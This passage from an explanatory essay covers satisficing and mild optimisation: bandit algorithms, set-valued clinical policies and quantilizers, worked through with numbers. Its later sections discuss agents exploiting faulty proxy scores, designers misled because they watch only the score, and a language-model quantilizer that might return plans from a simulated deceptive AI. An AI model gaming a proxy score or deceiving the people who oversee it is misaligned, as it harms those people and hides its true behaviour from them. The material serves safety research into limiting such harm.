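where E stands for the average over chance. An acceptable option adds nothing to satisficing regret, however much better another option may be.

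| Option | Average payoff | Regret per choice | Satisficing regret per choice, α = 0.6 | Satisficing regret per choice, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

For any learner that does well whatever the payoffs are, ordinary regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, T. This is because the best option may have a poor record through bad luck. The chance of such a misleading record after *n* tries shrinks roughly like e⁻ᶜⁿ for some constant *c*. But if the learner gives up on the best option, it loses something at every later step, so the expected loss is about T × e⁻ᶜⁿ. To keep this loss from growing with T, *n* has to be about log(T)/*c*. The learner must therefore keep trying options that look worse, although less and less often, because choosing one option tells it nothing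 new about the others.

Satisficing regret can stay below a fixed limit for any T, because the agent compares options with a threshold it already knows. Each time it chooses Y, it learns more about whether Y passes. Y's true average is 0.1 above the threshold, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the average of *n* payoffs from Y falls below 0.6 with probability at most e^(−2n × 0.1²). These probabilities sum to about 50 over all *n*, so the expected number of tries after which Y wrongly looks unacceptable is at most about 50, even if the agent runs forever. For Z, which is 0.2 below the threshold, the same calculation gives about 12 tries after which it wrongly looks acceptable. The agent explores for only a limited time after each mistake, so the expected total loss is finite.

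A satisficer can still earn less. If it settles on Y, its satisficing regret stops growing, but it earns 0.2 less per choice than it would with X, or 2,000 less over 10,000 choices.

To keep satisficing regret constant, the agent also has to keep checking the option it has chosen and be willing to drop it. Feng and colleagues note that a fixed test always leaves some chance of accepting a bad option, and an agent that then keeps that option loses more at every step. Satisficing regret therefore grows in proportion to T, even if slowly.

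*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) reaches a similar result for agents that accept an option once they are confident enough that it meets the level. Regret can stay bounded if the agent tolerates some fixed chance of being wrong, but it grows logarithmically if the agent maximises.

### How far the threshold is from the options

The constant limit on satisficing regret holds only if some option clears the threshold. If none does, as with α at 0.95 in the table, even the best option adds to satisficing regret at every step, and the total grows in proportion to T. Feng and colleagues report that ordinary regret under SAT-UCB still grows only logarithmically in this case, the slowest growth possible, because the algorithm falls back on UCB exploration.

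For SAT-UCB and similar algorithms, the limit grows as the best unacceptable option gets closer to the threshold α. This makes the guarantee worthless in many problems with a continuous range of options. For example, a shop choosing a price can usually find prices whose average profit falls short of the threshold by as little as you like.

Feng and colleagues designed an algorithm called SELECT to avoid this. It first runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while and picks at random one of the options that algorithm chose. It tries this option a set number of times, then keeps choosing it until the lower end of its range of plausible averages falls below α, at which point SELECT starts again. SELECT's limit depends on how far the best option is above α, and no longer on options just below α. Feng and colleagues also prove that with K options, no algorithm can guarantee a limit lower than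 some constant times K divided by that distance. Raising α from 0.6 to 0.89 when the best option averages 0.9 makes this minimum 30 times as large. A higher aspiration level is therefore harder to learn to meet, even when the best option exceeds it.

In a pricing test based on real avocado sales, SELECT did better than every other method tested, whether or not any price cleared the threshold. Its regret can still be very high in occasional runs, but a proposed variant makes such runs much rarer and raises average satisficing regret by only a constant amount. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) extends satisficing regret to problems where each choice also uses up a limited budget.

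An achievable threshold may also keep a learner away from harmful options. In the four-action example, a satisficing learner may settle on B or C before it ever tries D. This protection is unreliable, because SAT-UCB+ tries every option once at the start, and D's faulty score would then meet the threshold.

### An aspiration level that only the best option meets

If α is 0.8, X is the only acceptable option, and an agent that settles on an acceptable option also settles on the best one. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call the midpoint between the best and second-best averages an optimal aspiration level. At this level, RS keeps ordinary regret finite too. X's balance grows by 0.1 per try on average while the other balances shrink, so X eventually pulls ahead for good. Their argument implies that the agent will choose Y at most about

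½ + 4σ² / (μ₁ − μ₂)²

times on average, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two highest averages and σ² is the larger of the two options' payoff variances. For X and Y this is about 22 times, however long the agent runs. If Y paid off 88% of the time, it would be more than 1,000. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi acknowledge that their proof uses approximations, and they checked the limit with simulations.

The logarithmic minimum for ordinary regret still holds for learners with no advance information about the payoffs. An agent with the right α has a threshold that only the best option exceeds, although it isn't told which option that is. Feng and colleagues cite algorithms from 2013 and 2019 that also keep regret constant if they are given the best option's average payoff. The gain therefore comes from the information in the threshold, and a maximiser with similar information can get it too.

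### When the aspiration level is too high

Shinriki and colleagues show that RS behaves as if it estimated each option's value by mixing the aspiration level with the option's record:

estimate = (1 − ρᵢ) × α + ρᵢ × Eᵢ

Here ρᵢ is the option's share of all tries so far. If the agent stops choosing an option, ρᵢ shrinks and the estimate drifts back towards α. In one simulation, α was 0.6 and the agent had to alternate for 100 steps between an option that paid off 20% of the time and one that paid off 80% of the time. By the formula, the worse option's estimate should then be about 0.4. If the agent never tries it again, the estimate rises to about 0.58 by step 1,000. This does no harm here, because the better option's estimate is about 0.79. But if no option reached 0.6, the estimates for neglected options would keep rising above the current best option's, and the agent would never settle.

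When α is 1, a payoff of 1 leaves an option's balance unchanged and a payoff of 0 reduces it by 1, so RS always takes the option with the fewest failures. This keeps the failure counts roughly equal. Since X fails 10% of the time, Y 30% and Z 60%, X gets about two thirds of the choices, Y two ninths and Z one ninth. Compared with always choosing X, the agent loses an average of 0.1 per choice, which comes to about 1,000 after 10,000 choices and keeps growing.

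Shinriki and colleagues also compared several methods on problems with eight options, whose chances of paying off were drawn at random between 0 and 1, and measured ordinary regret averaged over 1,000 runs. With α halfway between the two highest chances, RS and Softsatisficing, a version of RS that chooses at random with unequal probabilities, both had lower regret than SAT-UCB+. With α at 1, the regret of RS and Softsatisficing grew linearly and their curves almost coincided, because Softsatisficing picks each option with probability proportional to 1/(α − Eᵢ) and RS ends up dividing its choices in the same proportions.

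They included Thompson sampling as a maximising baseline. It draws a plausible value for each option, given the results so far, and takes the option with the highest draw. They report advantages only over SAT-UCB+, and they didn't set out to show that any method was superior. The midpoint level also gives RS information about the payoffs that Thompson sampling doesn't have.

They also tested a version of RS that lowers its aspiration level when the evidence suggests it is too high, much as Simon proposed. The agent estimates how plausible it is, given each rival's record, that the rival is really as good as the current leader. The less plausible this becomes, the closer the level moves to the leader's average. Suppose α starts at 1, the leader averages 0.8 and its only rival averages 0.5. After two tries of the rival, the level is still 1. It falls to about 0.84 after 10 tries and to just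 above 0.80 after 20.

When the level started at 1, this version had lower regret than SAT-UCB+. SAT-UCB+ is fairly easy to beat in that setting, because hardly any option keeps an average of 1 for long, so it explores by ordinary UCB nearly all the time. The proof of finite regret for a fixed level doesn't cover this version, because the adjusted level may not lie between the two best averages.

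## Accepting any action that is likely enough to be best

The bandit algorithms above compare an option's average payoff so far with the aspiration level, and a short record can be misleading. An agent can allow for this by setting its threshold on a probability. Two of the readings of "good enough" in the umbrella example do this, and they can give opposite answers. One sets a bar on the probability of being best:

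{a : P(a is best) ≥ p}

The other sets a bar on the probability of reaching α, where δ is the chance of failure that the agent tolerates:

{a : P(value of a ≥ α) ≥ 1 − δ}

### Winning often and losing badly

Suppose the world is in one of two states, and the agent has to choose between X and Y before it knows which.

| Action | State 1 (60%) | State 2 (40%) | Chance of being best | Expected utility |
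|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11 | −100 | 60% | −33.4 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 40% | 10 |

A threshold of p = 0.5 accepts X and rejects Y, although X loses 33.4 on average and Y always gains 10. The rule ignores that X does better than Y by only 1 when it is the best action, and worse by 110 when it isn't. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 accepts both actions, and no threshold accepts only Y.

The rule based on an aspiration level does better here. If α is 10 and δ is 5%, it accepts Y and rejects X. But this rule also ignores how far an action falls short of α, so it accepts an action with a 4% chance of ruin at the same δ.

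The probability of being best is a sensible standard when all mistakes are equally bad. In a multiple-choice exam with one mark per question, the expected mark for an answer equals the probability that it is right, so a maximiser also gives the answer most likely to be best. The standard causes problems when some mistakes are a hundred times worse than others.

### Ten actions that nobody can tell apart

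Suppose there are ten actions whose true values differ slightly, and the agent has no idea which is highest. Each has a 10% chance of being best, so none is acceptable at a threshold of 0.2, even if all ten are excellent. Barring ties, the probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/*p* actions can pass a threshold of *p*. With *n* actions, at least one is guaranteed to pass only if *p* is 1/*n* or lower.

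If the ten actions were exactly equal and ties counted as best, each would be best with probability 1, so a negligible difference in value can change an action's probability of being best from 1 to 0.1. Near-copies can also change which of two different actions passes. For example, if X comes in two versions and a coin toss decides which pays a penny more, each version has a 30% chance of being the best action in state 1, while Y keeps its 40% chance of being best. A threshold of 0.35 that accepted both X and Y now accepts only Y.

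One fix is to count an action as good if its value is within a small distance ε of the best. All ten actions then pass if their values differ by less than ε. The fix also helps with the original X and Y. If ε is 1, Y is good in both states, so it passes any threshold. X still has only a 60% chance of being good, so a threshold of 0.9 accepts only Y. But someone has to choose ε, which requires knowing which differences in value matter.

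### How sure a learner has to be

A learner can use the same thresholds while it is still learning how much reward each option gives. In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard distinguish satisfaction, the level of reward an option should reach, from sufficiency, how confident the agent must be that the option reaches it. If only the best option reaches that level, being confident that an option reaches it is the same as being confident that the option is best. If the level is lower, several options may reach it.

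The algorithms add a margin for uncertainty to each option's average, as UCB does. In the standard version, where the agent seeks certainty that it has the best option, the margin is about 2.3 standard errors at the 100th choice and 3.7 at the 10,000th. It keeps growing, so the agent never stops exploring altogether. An agent that accepts a 5% chance of not having the best option uses a margin of about 2 standard errors throughout. In simulations with four options that averaged 1, 2, 3 and 4, this agent earned almost as much as the standard one and switched between options about half as often, which is an advantage where switching is expensive.

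For an agent with a known level, the algorithm chooses among options whose average plus margin reaches α. Suppose α is 2.5, δ is 5% and payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. By the paper's formula, the option that averages 2 can cause regret at most about 73 times, and the option that averages 1 at most about 9 times. Cutting δ to 1% raises the first limit to about 119.

These limits hold for any number of choices partly because Reverdy and colleagues count a choice as free of regret once the agent is at least 95% sure that it is acceptable, even if it isn't. The paper is too pessimistic when it argues that regret must grow logarithmically if the agent wants to be certain of reaching a known level. Its proof uses a limit for learners who don't know the level, but SAT-UCB is given the level and avoids that growth.

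So far the level has applied to an option's average payoff, but the paper has a second set of objectives for agents that need each single payoff to be high enough. Suppose two options have payoffs that follow bell curves, the first with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, and the second with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If the agent needs at least 2 every time, the first option yields enough about 75% of the time and the second about 84%. An animal that would starve after a single bad hour should therefore prefer the second option, while one that can average its food over a day should prefer the first.

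### Support weighed against cost

All these rules need someone to supply a level or a probability. Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, object that Simon's aspiration levels are arbitrary. An agent may miss better options if the level is too low, or find no acceptable option if it is too high. To set the level well, the agent would have to find out how good the best option is, which is the work satisficing is meant to avoid. The three authors propose comparing each option's benefits with its own costs instead.

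Their test comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who worked on how to decide which hypotheses to keep. Levi wanted hypotheses to be informative as well as probable, because someone who only wants to avoid error can keep every hypothesis and learn nothing. In his epistemic utility theory, we reject a hypothesis if its probability is too low compared with the information we would gain by rejecting it. Stirling and colleagues replace truth with success and information with saved resources. Each option *u* gets a share of the total support, S(u), and a share of the total cost, R(u), and both sets of shares add up to 1. The agent keeps the option if

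S(u) ≥ b · R(u)

Levi called *b* the index of boldness. A higher *b* puts more weight on saving resources.

The inequality follows from a choice between sets of options. Keeping whichever option would succeed has weight λ, and avoiding costs has weight 1 − λ. Apart from a constant and a change of scale, the expected utility of keeping a set is the sum of S(u) − b · R(u) over its members, with b = (1 − λ)/λ. This sum is largest when the set consists of the options for which the difference is zero or more. The test therefore selects the best set, although the individual options in it need not be best in any sense.

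Suppose a firm can send a parcel by air, rail or road. Their shares of support are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their shares of cost are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At *b* = 1 the firm keeps rail and road but drops air, which has the most support but an even larger share of cost. At *b* = 0.7 it keeps all three, and above *b* = 2 it keeps none. At least one option always passes if *b* is 1 or less, because if every option failed, adding up the inequalities would give 1 < *b*. A further condition removes any option if another is better on support or cost and no worse on the other.

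This solves the problem of the ten indistinguishable actions if their costs are equal, since each then has a tenth of the support and a tenth of the cost. It also rejects X in the two-state example if we measure support by the chance of being best and cost by the expected loss, because X then has 60% of the support but all of the cost. However, the shares don't depend on how large the costs are. If X gained 1,000 in state 1 and lost only 1 in state 2, its shares would be the same, and the rule would still reject it. The comparison also depends on the other options more than Stirling and colleagues suggest, because adding one option with a very large cost lowers every other option's share of the cost. The parameter *b* is also free, much like the aspiration level it replaces.

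Stirling and colleagues designed the rule mainly for groups, and they apply it to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners can each confess or stay silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. In this example, support represents short prison sentences for the individuals, and cost represents harm to the pair. The number *d* measures the prisoners' inclination to go separate ways, and *v* measures their willingness to take a risk for a better joint result.

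| Joint choice | Support | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | v | d |
| Both confess | 1 − v | v |
| One confesses (each case) | 0 | (1 − d − v)/2 |

At b = 1, only confessing together passes if d is 0.5 and v is 0.3, only silence passes if d is 0.2 and v is 0.6, and both pass if d is 0.2 and v is 0.4. The prisoners can therefore cooperate under this rule, but only because d and v already describe how cooperative the prisoners are. A conventional game theorist could include the same attitudes in the prisoners' utilities, which would make it a different game.

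### Choosing each action as often as it might be best

Thompson sampling, the maximising baseline in Shinriki and colleagues' tests, also uses the probability that an action is best, but it has no threshold. It draws one random sample from its probability distribution over the actions' values and takes the action that is best in that sample. Its chance of choosing an action therefore equals the probability it assigns to that action being best. With ten indistinguishable actions, it picks each a tenth of the time, so it always has an action to take.

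Suppose an agent uses Thompson sampling to choose between X and Y many times, and the state is unknown but never changes. The agent has a 60% chance of starting with X. If it loses 100 by taking X, it learns that the state is 2 and takes Y from then on. If it starts with Y, it learns nothing, because Y yields 10 in both states, and it is again 60% likely to try X next. It will eventually try X, so it has a 40% chance of suffering the loss once and a 60% chance of gaining an extra 1 on nearly every later choice.

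Whether that is worthwhile depends on the number of choices, T. Compared with always taking Y, trying X at the start gains 0.6 × T and loses 0.4 × 110 = 44 on average, so it comes out ahead if T is at least 74. Thompson sampling doesn't take T into account. If there is only one choice, it averages about −16, while Y gives 10. If the state instead changes at random before every choice, the long-run averages are −33.4 for X and 10 for Y, and an agent that knows them always takes Y.

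Sampling also offers little protection against a faulty score. In the four-action example, an agent that thinks D's score is 80% likely to be right would take D 80% of the time, because these probabilities come from the agent's beliefs and don't depend on how rarely people take D.

### Offering a person every near-optimal action

When several actions pass a test, the agent may leave the choice to a person. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, developed this idea for decision support, mainly in medicine. A set-valued policy gives a set of actions for each situation, and the clinician picks one. Milani Fard and Pineau offer a set because several treatments may be nearly equal, so that the clinician can choose by side effects or the patient's wishes, or because there may be too little data to tell which treatment is best. They concentrate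 on near-equal treatments and require a good result even if the user always picks the worst action on offer.

Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, express this requirement as

V(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V*(s)

where V*(s) is the best achievable value from state *s*, V(s) is the value if the user always makes the worst permitted choice, and ζ is the margin. They use a percentage because a fixed margin would be too generous to the sickest patients. Losing 5 points matters much more to a patient whose value is 10 than to one whose value is 90.

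Small losses can compound under the obvious method, which is to list every action whose value is within 5% of the best, assuming perfect treatment afterwards. Suppose a patient with an 80% chance of survival faces ten decisions, and each list includes an action that lowers the current chance by 5% of its value. Choosing that action every time reduces the chance of survival to 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 48%.

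Tang and colleagues instead value each action by assuming that all later choices will be the worst that the lists permit. In this example, the last list can include the slightly worse action, but that uses up the whole margin, so the nine earlier lists contain only the best action. The guarantee can therefore leave the clinician with much less choice. Tang and colleagues prove that such a policy exists if rewards are never negative and no state can recur. Otherwise one may not exist, because adding an action to a list can lower the values so far that the action no longer qualifies.

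They tested the method on records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They grouped the patients' measurements into 750 health states and divided treatment into 25 four-hour actions, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died in hospital. The algorithm learned from 70% of the patients and was tested on a separate 20%.

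With a 5% margin, half of the states had more than one acceptable action. Tang and colleagues used two statistical methods to estimate how patients would have fared:

| Treatment | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Single best action | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Any listed action, 5% margin | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The lists score 8% below the single best action by one method and 3% below by the other, roughly what the margin allows. The patients' actual treatment averaged 73.1, but this comparison is weak evidence that the algorithm treats sepsis better than doctors do. Nobody treated a patient with it, and Tang and colleagues stress the limits of such estimates.

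Many of the lists made medical sense, for instance by grouping similar amounts of fluid, and healthier patients had more options. In some states, however, very high doses of both treatments counted as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that treatment made little difference. The records could also be misleading, because doctors give the highest doses mostly to the sickest patients. A clinician would still not consider very high doses interchangeable with no treatment, and the reward depended only on survival.

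*Quasi-optimal Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions* (Li, Zhou and Zhu, 2023) presents a method for choosing treatment doses on a continuous scale that gives zero probability to every dose outside a near-optimal range. Many standard methods draw doses from a bell curve, which leaves some chance of a dangerously high dose. In this method, the probability of a dose within the range is proportional to how far its value exceeds a cut-off set by a parameter μ. If value falls off with the square of the distance from the best dose, the width of the range grows with the cube root of μ.

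Li and colleagues applied this to insulin doses for 12 people with type 1 diabetes. They simulated each learned policy in situations that had led to unsafe blood sugar in the records. Quasi-optimal learning brought blood sugar into the safe range 82.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for IQN, which they chose as a safety-focused baseline, and 44.6% for SAC, which uses a bell curve. It also had the highest estimated return for 9 of the 12 patients. The simulator was a model fitted to the same records, so these percentages depend on how well that model predicts blood sugar.

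A set can also be long because the agent knows too little. In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) build sets that contain a best treatment with a chosen probability, such as 95%. One of their methods takes a range of plausible values for each treatment, finds the highest lower end, and keeps every treatment whose range reaches it. If the ranges are 60 to 70, 55 to 66 and 40 to 58, it keeps the first two, because the third never reaches 60. The probability applies to the set as a whole, so ten indistinguishable treatments would all stay in. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues warn that such a set may also include clearly worse treatments. With little data, the ranges are wide and nearly every treatment stays in, so a clinician shouldn't take a long list as evidence that every treatment on it is good.

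People choosing from a set of actions narrowed by an AI agent can do better than either the people or the agent would alone. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about fighting wildfires. An AI agent scored the possible actions, and players could choose only those that scored within a set margin of the highest score. With the best margin, players did about 30% better than people without help and over 2% better than the agent. Most of the gain over unaided people came from the agent, which played far better than they did, but the players' lead over the agent suggests that their own judgement also helped.

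These sets depend on the scores the system uses to build them. In the four-action example, D scores 100 and the next action scores 8, so a 5% margin leaves D as the only choice. A clinician with a list of recommendations could ignore it and take C. The players in the wildfire game couldn't choose an action outside the set, because the system blocked all of them.

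## The case for sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

A clinician can overrule a list that contains only D, but an agent acting alone needs another protection against a faulty score. A modest threshold doesn't provide it. Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe a system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips and accepts any plan with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers may be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, which would pass. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested satisficing for AI agents, acknowledged this flaw. Satisficing works well here only if the system finds easy plans before extreme ones.

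Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which she introduced in *Quantilizers* (2015), uses the base distribution as a source of information alongside the score. In the four-action example, people take D only once in a thousand times, which is a reason for caution however high D's score is. MIRI calls the quantilizer a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The score directs it towards good outcomes, perhaps by new means, and the base distribution keeps it close to ordinary, more predictable actions. For example, an agent asked to reduce cancer rates could succeed by spreading another fatal illness. An incomplete score might rank this plan very high, but people would hardly ever try it, so a quantilizer is unlikely to either.

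*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely fine, even if nobody has inspected any of them, but a very selective search might choose among only bad apples. The paper therefore finds quantilizing attractive partly because designers can trust a class of actions without trusting each action in it.

### From imitation to maximisation

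Let γ(a) be the base probability of action *a*, and U(a) its proxy score. To build a q-quantilizer, where *q* is above 0 and at most 1, we rank the actions by score and add up their base probabilities from the top until the total reaches *q*. The action that brings the total to *q* is the cut-off action. If H is the set of actions ranked above it, the quantilizer takes each action with probability

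Q(a) = γ(a)/q, if *a* is above the cut-off

Q(a) = 1 − γ(H)/q, if *a* is the cut-off action

Q(a) = 0, if *a* is below the cut-off

Carey (2019) gives this definition in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, following Taylor. Actions with equal scores can go in any order.

The cut-off action needs a separate line because it may be only partly inside the top fraction. With q = 0.3 in the four-action example, D and C are above the cut-off and fill the top 10% of the base distribution. B is the cut-off action, and only 20 percentage points of its 40% base probability fit in the top 30%. Dividing these amounts by 0.3 gives D a probability of 0.33%, C 33% and B the remaining 66.67%.

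When *q* is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* falls, it concentrates on higher-scoring actions. When *q* is at or below the base probability of the top-scoring action, the agent always takes that action. In the four-action example, that means taking D whenever *q* is 0.001 or less. Even then, the agent differs from a maximiser because it never takes an action with a base probability of zero, however high the score.

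An agent can approximate a 0.1-quantilizer without listing every possible action. It draws 1,000 actions from the base distribution, ranks them, and picks one at random from the top 100.

### Why the hidden cost rises by at most 1/q

The main argument for quantilizing is that it limits how much harm a faulty score can do. The hidden cost c(a) is the amount by which the score overstates an action's true value. In the four-action example, it is 1,100 for D and zero for the rest. We assume the score never understates an action's true value, so the hidden cost is never negative.

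The first step is to show that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Above the cut-off the two sides are equal, and below it the left side is zero. For the cut-off action, which we can call *a\**, we use the fact that its base probability and those of the actions above it add up to at least *q*:

γ(H) + γ(a\*) ≥ q

Dividing by *q* and rearranging gives

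1 − γ(H)/q ≤ γ(a\*)/q

The left side is the probability with which the quantilizer takes the cut-off action, so the limit holds there too.

The second step is to multiply each action's probability by its hidden cost and add up the results. Because no cost is negative, the inequality still holds after the multiplication:

E_Q[c] = Σₐ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σₐ γ(a)c(a)/q = E_γ[c]/q

Here E_Q is the average over the quantilizer's choices and E_γ the average over the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If *k* is the average hidden cost under the base distribution, the quantilizer's true value V satisfies

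E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q

The proof holds no matter which actions are harmful or why the score is wrong. The designers can calculate the average score E_Q[U], so they only have to estimate *k*. But the limit on harm is relative to the base distribution, so if ordinary actions already do a lot of harm, a quantilizer may do 1/q times as much.

The same limit applies to good actions. If people would take some brilliant action once in a billion times, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it at most once in ten million times. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work that covers AI safety, similarly warns that if a good future is very unlikely given the way things are now, a quantilizer may fall short of it by design.

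### An adversary who places the costs

Other rules also limit hidden costs, but Taylor proved that none of them offers a better combination of score and guarantee. To see why, we can imagine an adversary who knows the agent's rule and can put hidden costs on any actions, as long as their average under the base distribution is at most *k*. We use the adversary to find the worst case, without assuming that anyone is really tampering with the score.

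The adversary can add a large cost to a rare action with little effect on the average. Adding 1,000 to the cost of A, which people take half the time, raises the average by 500, while adding 1,000 to the cost of D raises it by only 1. The adversary does the most damage by putting the whole cost on the action that the agent favours most compared with the base distribution. If the agent takes that action *t* times as often as people do, its expected hidden cost is *t* × *k*. If people never take the action but the agent sometimes does, the adversary can make its cost as large as they like without affecting the average.

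An agent that wants to keep its worst-case cost to at most k/q must therefore give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. Given these caps, the agent gets the highest average score by filling the top-scoring action up to its cap, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is exactly what a quantilizer does. Any other mix gives probability to a lower-scoring action while leaving room under the cap of a higher-scoring one, so moving probability to the higher-scoring action would raise the average score.

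We can check this against an agent that always takes C. If *k* is 1.1, as in the four-action example, the adversary can give C a hidden cost of 1.1/0.099, or about 11.1, which reduces its true value from 8 to −3.1. A quantilizer with q = 0.099 has the same worst-case cost, but its average score is about 8.93 because it sometimes takes D.

But given where the costs actually fall in the example, always taking C is worth 8, while the 0.099-quantilizer averages about −2.2. The optimality result assumes that designers know only the average hidden cost, not where it falls. If they have good reason to think faults are concentrated at the very highest scores, they may do better by excluding the top of the ranking before they sample. In the example, excluding the top 0.1% would remove D.

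Assuming an adversary also makes the guarantee pessimistic when errors have little to do with scores. If every action had a hidden harm of 1.1, the base distribution and a 0.1-quantilizer would both average 1.1, although the guarantee allows the quantilizer up to 11. The pessimism is justified for exploits, because the fault that makes an action harmful also gives it a high score.

Combining imitation and maximisation in a simpler way doesn't give the same protection. Carey considers agents that choose the action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to demonstrations. Such an agent always takes the same action, so the adversary can put all the loss on that action. If the agent has a very large number of possible actions, each with a tiny base probability, there is no limit to the loss.

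### Choosing q

With q = 0.5, the quantilizer takes B 80% of the time, C 19.8% and D 0.2%. Its average true value is

0.8 × 6 + 0.198 × 8 − 0.002 × 1000 = 4.384

This is slightly better than imitation, which averages 4.192, and far better than the −329 of a satisficer that picks among the same three actions with equal probability. With q = 0.1, B drops out. The quantilizer takes C 99% of the time and D 1%, which gives

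0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 1000 = −2.08

| q | Chance of taking D | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.292 | 4.192 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 6.584 | 4.384 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 8.92 | −2.08 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 17.2 | −92.8 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 100 | −1000 |

A smaller *q* excludes more of the mediocre actions but makes D more likely. The best value here is 0.5. Below about 0.45 the quantilizer does worse than imitation, and below about 0.13 its average is negative. The hidden cost in every row is 1.1/q, which equals the proof's upper bound because D is the only action with a hidden cost and it ranks first.

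The average proxy score rises as *q* falls, so designers who watch only the score will think the agent is improving. *Embedded Agency* describes *q* as a knob that seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the agent fails, possibly all at once. Watching the outcomes may not help much either. A 0.1-quantilizer takes D in one choice out of 100 and gets a true value of 8 in the rest, so someone who tests it 50 times has a 60% chance of never seeing it take D.

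If the designers know *k*, they can choose the *q* with the highest guaranteed value, which is the average score minus k/q. For the four actions, the answer changes as follows:

| Average hidden cost under the base distribution, k | q with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Below 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 0.09 to 0.29 | 0.1 |
| 0.29 to 1.29 | 0.5 |
| Above 1.29 | 1 |

If *k* is above 5.29, even imitation has no guarantee of a positive value, and the designers may prefer an agent that does nothing.

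*k* is hard to estimate. Designers who try a thousand ordinary actions may well miss D, estimate *k* as zero and choose the smallest *q*, which is the worst choice. More trials help, but no number of harmless trials can rule out a rarer and more harmful action. The designers need an independent reason to believe that ordinary actions do limited harm on average, such as long experience of people doing the same kind of task.

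### Where a trusted distribution could come from

Human behaviour is a natural source for the trusted distribution, with each action weighted by how likely a person is to take it. In the most direct version, people demonstrate a task many times, and the designers rank the demonstrations by score and train the agent to imitate the top fraction. Carey points out that anything the designers want but leave out of the score must be present in the demonstrations. Suppose a delivery driver is scored only on time taken, and the demonstrators break the speed limit on one trip in ten. If those are the fastest trips, a 0.1-quantilizer speeds every time. If the demonstrators speed on only one trip in a thousand, it speeds on at most one trip in a hundred.

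Demonstrations cover only tasks people have already done. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post that expands on a suggestion in Taylor's paper, considers training a language model on human writing and asking it how a good person would do a new task. Sampling many answers and ranking them would give a quantilizer for almost any task people can describe in words.

The model might instead produce the plan of someone who only thinks they are good. Asking for the plan of an extremely capable person gets better answers but adds risks, since a brilliant biologist may invent something useful that also makes engineered pandemics easier. These problems grow as *q* shrinks. The top answers may come from simulating a biologist more capable than anyone alive, or a deceptive AI system posing as a human biologist. If one answer in a million comes from simulating such an AI system, a 0.01-quantilizer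 returns one at most once in 10,000 times, but if *q* is one in a million, it could do so every time.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing adds little to a model of human behaviour, because it makes the model more powerful only by making it more dangerous. One reader fairly replied that quantilizing should be compared with systems that don't start from human behaviour. Quantilizing may well be safer than those if the base distribution really is safe and the task doesn't need a very small *q*, but both conditions are hard to meet.

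Another drawback is the amount of sampling required. Finding an answer in the top hundredth takes about 100 draws, finding one in the top millionth takes about a million, and every halving of *q* doubles the number. Training a larger model may improve the answers with less computation. The designers could also train a second model on the selected answers, so that they do most of the sampling only once.

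A learned model also differs from the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines agents penalised for departing from a model of a trusted person's behaviour. The data can't rule out that the person would do some strange things, so the model gives those actions small positive probabilities, which an agent seeking a high score can exploit. The paper isn't about quantilizers, but they have the same weakness. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the person never takes D and a 10% chance that they take it 1% of the time. A model that averages over the two possibilities gives D a probability of 0.1%, as in the four-action example, even if the person would never take it. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 would then always take D.

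The proposed remedy is a pessimistic model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible account of the person gives it. D then gets zero. The probabilities in such a model usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If one of the plausible accounts is correct, no action gets a higher probability than the real person would give it, so a quantilizer could use the model without weakening the 1/q limit. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* summarizes the change as replacing "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" with "Don't do anything I might never do". However, someone may have to remain available to help for as long as the agent is running.

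### How much the base distribution has to do already

In their 2016 paper, Taylor and colleagues call the choice of distribution the main problem with quantilizers. Designers need a distribution that is safe to sample from at random, but whose top 1% is likely to solve the task.

We can work out when a distribution meets both conditions in a simple case. Suppose an ordinary attempt at a task succeeds with probability *s*, success is worth *B*, failure is worth nothing, and the score correctly identifies the successes. A quantilizer with q = s always succeeds, and its guaranteed value is

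B − k/s = (sB − k)/s

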